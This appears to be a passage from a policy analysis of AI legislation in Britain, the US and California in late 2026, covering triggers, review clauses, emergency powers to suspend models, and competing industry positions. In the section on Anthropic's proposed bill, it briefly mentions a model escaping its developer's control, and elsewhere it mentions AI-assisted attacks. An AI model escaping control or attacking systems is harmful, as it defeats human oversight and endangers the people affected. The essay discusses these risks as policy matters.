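The government's formal reply to the business committee would normally be due by mid-January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave an early indication of that reply on 30 November, twelve days after the report came out, when he appeared before the chairs of the select committees.

The prime minister set out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, claimed that the prime minister had taken many principles from the committee's report (Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

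The committee's and Burnham's proposals overlap, particularly on incidents and independent checks. But the committee wanted legal duties, while Burnham, according to 10 Downing Street, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This gives MPs an obvious person to question and makes it harder for departments to blame one another for delay.

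Burnham put most of his effort into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude when Britain hosts the G20 group of large economies. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to 27–28 November 2027. At the pace Epoch counted, the leading model would change about seven more times before then. The business committee also wants a global agreement, and asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months. It added that international talks must not delay domestic safeguards.

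Burnham told MPs that the speed of a recent hack of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, suggested the use of AI tools. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, and part of the rise could come from organisations looking harder for them.

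### Tools for acting in time

A legislature can save time by settling some questions before an emergency. The simplest way is to agree in advance on the criteria for a law, as the science committee proposed in 2024.

Britain already does something like this with inflation. Ministers set the Bank of England a target of 2%. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below that, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do. Because the threshold is set in advance, nobody has to argue about whether a miss is serious enough to need an explanation.

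The government's criterion for an AI law is much looser. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public adequately (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). As evidence that the arrangements were working, he said that Britain had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. A few weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without an AISI test, and it is unclear whether that was the kind of failure he meant. If he had said in August that one refusal, or three, would count, MPs could have held him to it.

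A trigger can oblige a minister to introduce a bill by a certain date or explain publicly why not, but it can't force Parliament to pass anything, because a parliament can always change its mind. A trigger's criteria also go out of date. If ministers had chosen a quick biology test in 2024, most leading models would since have passed it, and Anthropic found that passing such tests doesn't prove much.

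The criteria and the evidence on whether AI has met them both need regular review. The Climate Change Act 2008 provides a model. An independent committee reports to Parliament on Britain's progress every summer, and the government has to answer by mid-October. The duty to answer is useful because legislators can easily ignore a report that comes without a government response, as the history of performance reporting shows. An annual cycle would be slow for AI, so the science committee's suggestion of quarterly reviews was reasonable, though four replies a year might soon become routine paperwork.

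A review clause requires a government or legislature to re-examine a law by a set date or after a set event. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a strong one. Every six months, MPs voted on whether to keep the Act's temporary emergency powers, and each time they kept them. The votes made ministers defend the powers in public, but a majority that supports the government will usually renew what the government wants to keep.

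What happens if nobody acts matters as much as the date. The American package that Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. Saxena reported that the ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. If a divided Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back, so the ban's supporters would have to win a second vote to keep it. A clause that kept the ban in force until Congress repealed it would favour those supporters.

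Ministers can act faster when an existing law lets them add detail by regulation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave them such a power over AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used it when Rough described it in October.

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 shows how such a power can work with a vote. When ministers want to control a new drug, they consult a council of experts and then ask both Houses to approve an order. The business committee's division of labour is similar, with AISI in place of the council. Ministers can go against the advice, as they did in 2008 when they decided to put cannabis in a stricter class, but they have to defend that choice themselves. The vote is the weak part of the process, because members can only accept or reject an order of this type, and MPs have not voted one down since the 1970s.

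Ministers may also leave a power unused. A 2023 law lets the Treasury bring technology companies under the supervision of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority if banks depend heavily on them. CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems* reports that in January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee complained that no company was in the arrangement, which had existed for more than a year. The committee wanted the government to name the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. According to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*, it also warned that a "wait and see" approach could expose customers and the financial system to serious harm.

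### Emergency powers to suspend a model

Drug law also has a faster route for emergencies. Since 2011 ministers have been able to ban a new substance immediately for up to a year, but the ban ends after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. An AI law could similarly let a minister or regulator suspend a model the day the evidence arrived, and Parliament would decide within weeks whether the suspension should continue. That would be quick enough for a case like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched four weeks after its first warning.

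The British government rejected an emergency power to switch off AI in September 2026. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the government also thought companies had a clear responsibility to develop their products safely.

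The first argument is strong when anyone can download the model, or when an attack comes from a server in another country. It is weaker when a company runs the model on its own servers and sells British hospitals access to it. An order to stop those sales would protect the hospitals from the model's own failures, even if it protected no one abroad. Stopping an attack from overseas would still require help from the company or another government.

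California took the opposite approach. On 18 November, the day the business committee published its report, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), his recommendations would also have the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing at every stage of development, and allow limits on AI that designs its own successors. He had already signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on outside assessors and auditors. The shutdown power was only a proposal, made about two months after Newsom ordered the work.

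Anthropic has drafted a much narrower power for the US. Under its bill, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

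Going through a judge takes longer than relying on a minister's order, but it protects a company from a government that wants to punish it for political reasons. The threshold is more doubtful. The law firm notes that none of the incidents companies have recently disclosed did damage on that scale. The government could still argue that one of them showed a near-term risk, but it would have to prove this with evidence the company holds.

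### The dispute over binding rules

Many opponents of an AI law accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that a law would help, partly because the technology changes so quickly. A statute written in 2023 around the dangers of chatbots might have done little to address a swarm of agents breaking into another company.

That is a good argument against putting particular tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against giving a regulator the power to see a model, receive incident reports and stop a release, since these powers would be useful whatever danger came next. The business committee also thinks regulation must become more flexible, and delegated powers are one way to do that.

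The government prefers to regulate AI mostly where people use it. The medicines regulator would oversee AI in medicine, for example, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee it online. These bodies know their industries, and a new regulator might duplicate their work. In an April 2026 answer, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan applied this approach to "the vast majority" of AI systems. That wording allows for an exception, and Labour's manifesto had promised one for the handful of companies with the most powerful models. The existing regulators also have little basis for acting when a model does harm before anyone has used it, as happened to Hugging Face.

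A more familiar objection is that legislation could stifle innovation and make Britain less competitive. Early in 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully, to avoid both effects, according to Westminster Brief. In 2024 another Lords committee argued that too narrow a focus on safety could leave the country behind (Tech Monitor).

The business committee replied that people won't adopt technology they don't trust. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion a year. The bottom of that range would be worth about £12 billion. It seems plausible that a hospital would buy AI more readily if someone independent had tested it, but the estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

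A legislature can also limit a law's cost by exempting small firms. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The peer who complained in January added that uncertainty also costs companies money when a government promises rules and doesn't produce them.

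The hardest objection to answer is about competition between countries. Most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies, which the committee admits are beyond Britain's legal reach. If Britain's rules were much stricter than America's, a company could launch its models in Britain later or not at all, and British firms would lose a useful tool while the risk from abroad stayed the same. President Trump makes a similar argument about China. A government can demand more if it controls access to a large market, as the European Union does, or hosts a developer's laboratories, as Britain does with Google DeepMind. But Britain alone can't do much about a model trained in Texas, so the case for a British law rests partly on the hope that other countries will pass similar ones.

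### Who wants binding rules

| Company or government | Position in late 2026 | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants binding national rules for the largest developers | Sent members of Congress a draft bill |
| OpenAI | Accepts some binding rules, starting with incident reporting | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind | Gives priority to standards, without clearly backing or opposing a law | Signed the EU's code of practice |
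| Meta | Stresses that Britain already has regulators for particular industries | Refused to sign the EU's code |
| UK government | Would legislate if voluntary arrangements failed; wants an international agreement | Set up a cabinet committee and put AI on the G20 agenda |
| President Trump | Thinks existing powers are enough | Signed a voluntary accord and ordered challenges to state laws |
| California | Wants compulsory independent testing and a shutdown power | Has SB 53 in force |
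| European Union | Requires developers to reduce serious risks | Has the AI Act in force |

Company support makes a law easier to pass, but companies also have their own interests. A law could favor large developers, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't, though this is less of a worry if the law exempts new competitors. A legislator can learn more by checking which existing laws a company's preferred law would replace. Anthropic's bill would add duties in most of the US, but it would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which might remove some duties in California.

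Companies can also act on their own. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that, on the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. No legislature had asked for the delay, and none could have extended it.

Members of Congress from both parties disagree with the president about new rules for AI developers. In September, senators including the Republican leader, John Thune, were discussing requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules.

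Democrats then won November's elections easily, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, who campaigns for stronger rules, gives those totals in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of an AI law, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. Wiblin thinks supporters have a better chance with popular measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, or with rules attached to a bill that Congress has to pass.
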